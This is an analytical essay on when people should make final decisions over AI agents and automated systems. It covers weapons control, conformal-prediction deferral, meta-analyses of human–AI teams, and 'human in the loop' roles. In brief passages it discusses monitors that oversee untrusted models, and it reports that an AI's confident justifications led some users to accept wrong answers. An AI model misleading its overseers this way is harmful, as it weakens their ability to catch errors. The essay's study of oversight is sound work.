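The argument for having a person decide each serious case is strongest where a mistake can't be undone. In the debate on weapons, Peter Asaro and others insist that an operator must make a "near-time decision" to begin each attack. Circumstances change after a rule is written, and a person looking at the target may see something the rule's author never imagined. Some go further and say that a machine should never control whether a human lives or dies, however accurate it becomes. The practical objection is that, with enough serious cases, reviewers will have only eleven seconds for each. Defenders can reply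 that the organisation should then slow down or do less, which is a defensible answer, though hard to accept for a company whose rivals don't do the same.

The alternative is to set rules in advance. Mark Roorda argues that an autonomous weapon can remain under sufficient human control without an operator at the moment of attack, provided that commanders have followed a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who discuss his argument, agree that control can work at a distance but doubt that present procedures are enough. A commander would have to judge how accurate the weapon is, whether it could comply with the law in that particular place, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators were trained. The finance director who writes rules for fifty agents has an easier job, but must also predict how the agents will behave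 in situations that haven't happened yet.

A person or system has to recognise an exception before anyone can handle it. The EDPS warns against assuming that automated systems will hand unusual cases to a person. A system may detect that its uncertainty is high and still proceed if its designers gave it no way to defer.

Sterz and colleagues describe one way to do this, called conformal prediction, in which the machine proposes a set of possible answers instead of one. The method guarantees that the set contains the right answer with at least a chosen probability, say 95%. The machine acts on its own if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. On some tasks, people who choose from such a set are more accurate than people who choose freely. However, the guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the old ones used to set the method up, and a criminal may deliberately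 break that assumption with a new kind of false invoice. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Blueprint for Keeping Humans in Control of AI* describes related work by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati at Stanford, in which an agent learns through a cooperative game when to check with a person and when to act alone.

An advantage of using machines to supervise other machines is that software can read every action. Overman and Bayati have also designed a way for pools of human or AI supervisors to oversee a model that its user doesn't fully trust. People would then decide which monitors to rely on and what those monitors should block. Because they would be judging the monitor instead of the invoice, they need to know how often the monitor fails. The company can find this out by planting errors.

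Asking the agent whether it is sure is not enough. Fortune (2026) reports that when people who worked closely with an AI system asked it to check its own answers, its confident justifications persuaded some of them to accept wrong ones. A separate monitor reduces this danger but doesn't remove it.

A consensus report that grew out of an international meeting in Singapore in May 2026 comes closest to the view that people should set rules and handle exceptions. Its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included AI companies, government institutes, universities and campaign groups. The report says that people cannot approve every action as agents take longer and more complex chains of actions. It says people should instead decide at defined points, which depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, and can give more freedom to agents that prove reliable. The report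 also accepts batch review and AI-assisted oversight, but it cautions that people may struggle to verify the oversight when developers use AI to oversee AI.

Some of the contributors work for companies that sell agents and would benefit from fewer approvals. Their claim about volume is still hard to dispute, because queues form at even 100 requests an hour. But much of the case for human decisions still holds, because people who want a person to decide each serious case have not asked for one to approve every order lookup.

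### Are people and machines better together?

Giving a person the final decision is a good idea only if that person tends to decide well. People sometimes override a correct output because they distrust the machine or overrate their own judgment, and these overrides will harm a company that always accepts them.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the analysis is close to a direct test of humans as final judges. Results are given as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

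People with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but overall they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from a single experiment, with the same set-up and an equally accurate AI, illustrate the pattern.

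| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. People who were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews had little basis for deciding when the AI was wrong.

These results are now mostly of historical interest, because few of the systems were like today's language models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also notes that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues counted only the studies from 2022 and 2023. The loss reappeared in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026), which analysed 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than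 the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

The loss in the newer analysis comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most of the experiments never tested the AI alone. AI agents also found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. Still, the loss appears in two largely separate bodies of evidence. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways too, so the researchers treat this as an idea to test in future experiments.

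The experiments may underrate people. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten had told any participants whether their answers were right. A typical participant made about 30 decisions in one session without getting any feedback. With feedback, humans and AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and without it slightly worse (g = −0.17), but neither figure was clearly different from zero.

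The pattern was stronger when the AI explained its answers. Explanations were associated with a clear loss when people got no feedback (g = −0.31) and a likely gain when they did (g = 0.3). Plausibly, people can't learn which explanations to believe unless they see how cases turn out. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the link may have another cause, but it still adds to the case for showing clerks what happened to the payments they refused.

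### When an override adds value

Experienced staff can do much better than participants in a half-hour experiment. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

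The staff didn't know about the fault, but they had heard what the caller said and could look at other information about the family. An override is useful when the person has, or can get, information that the machine lacks. For example, a clerk might remember that a supplier has never banked abroad, or have time to phone and check. A clerk who has only the information the agent had, and is worse at judging it, would do better to follow the agent.

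An override doesn't have to be right most of the time to be worth making. Suppose that paying a false invoice would cost the company £18,000, while wrongly refusing a genuine one would lose a £400 discount. If p is the chance that the invoice is false, refusing is worthwhile when

p × £18,000 > (1 − p) × £400

which is true whenever p is above about 2.2%. A clerk who refused 46 such payments and was wrong about 45 of them would break even. An accuracy score that counts every mistake equally, as many experiments do, would make this clerk look hopeless.

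By the same calculation, however, a clerk who wants to release a payment that the machine has blocked would need to be almost 98% sure that the invoice was genuine. A company could therefore let one clerk refuse any payment on suspicion, but require a second person's approval or a phone call to the supplier before anyone releases a blocked payment. People would still make the final decision, but it would be harder for them to override the software where mistakes are expensive.

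### When the human is there for show

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that human oversight can do harm even when nobody overrides anything. The 41 policy documents he examined assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but the evidence suggests that they often can't. Requiring oversight then makes a flawed system look safe, which helps an agency justify using it. Green proposes that before an institution uses an algorithm, it should have to show that using it is appropriate and that people can provide the planned oversight.

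The EDPS describes how police in Durham, England, introduced software in 2017 that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers formally decided between custody and rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the rating. The EDPS calls this "quasi-automation" and says that adding a human shouldn't be a way to deflect accountability.

Green's test seems right for anyone who wants to count the reviewer as a safeguard, but it is demanding. An agency that applied it strictly might keep using unaided staff who make more mistakes than staff with AI.

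A human reviewer can be blamed for a failure over which they had little control. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology and the company behind it.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had been looking at a phone and was not blameless, but Uber had decided to have one person watch a car that seldom needed help. Kozlovski argues that designating the safety driver as responsible would not be enough to satisfy tracing. The driver would also need suitable training and a system that makes it feasible to act in time.

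People in this position may not feel responsible, whatever an inquiry decides. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment that ended with a drone crash. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

Some of the confusion arises because organisations want a human for different reasons and don't say which. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, distinguishes nine roles for the human. The last column of this table applies them to the reviewer with eleven seconds per case.

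| Role | What the person is there to do | Can the reviewer do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, bias and bad handling of unusual cases | Only obvious errors |
| Resilience | Stop the system or act as a backup in an emergency | Perhaps stop it |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | No |
| Dignitary | Make sure that people affected are treated as people | No |
| Accountability | Take legal responsibility or blame | Yes, but unfairly |
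| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something, or represent human values | Yes, as a gesture |
| Friction | Slow the process down | By eleven seconds |
| Warm body | Keep a job for a human | Yes |
| Interface | Help people to deal with the system | No |

The roles that the reviewer can fully perform barely help a supplier whose money has gone abroad. A company that says only that it has "a human in the loop" could mean any of the nine roles. Crootof and colleagues also warn, in a passage quoted by the EDPS, that hybrid systems can "foster the worst of both worlds", where a slow human delays a fast machine but still has no time to think because of the machine's speed.

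### Why a named person still matters

People may want a human to have the last word for reasons other than accuracy, so the experiments on accuracy don't settle whether one should. Someone who loses a job may reasonably want a person to have considered the case and been open to changing their mind. A machine's decision doesn't provide that even when it is correct, and neither does a reviewer with eleven seconds to decide. This argument from dignity therefore supports having people decide fewer cases and spend longer on each, but it doesn't support requiring a human signature on every case.

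Accountability is the other reason. Kozlovski separates three things people mean when they call someone responsible. The person may deserve blame or praise, may be the one who can explain the decision, or may have shown something about their values in making it. An agent can produce an explanation, but nobody can sensibly discipline it. If the company names a person in advance, the supplier in Leeds at least has someone who must answer its questions and has the authority to put things right.

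Merely naming a person as the final judge would create another moral crumple zone. The company therefore has to give that person the power, time and information the role requires, or name somebody who already has them. A clerk who can hold a payment and call the supplier could be the final judge of that payment. The finance director should be the final judge of how many payments each clerk handles in an hour, since no clerk can change that number.

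The stakes determine how much accuracy is worth giving up to have a human decide. Matching an invoice to an order involves nobody's dignity, so if an agent does it better than people, the company has little reason to let a clerk overrule it without new information. If the same software recommended dismissing the clerk, a manager should hear the clerk's side and make the decision, even if the software had the better record.
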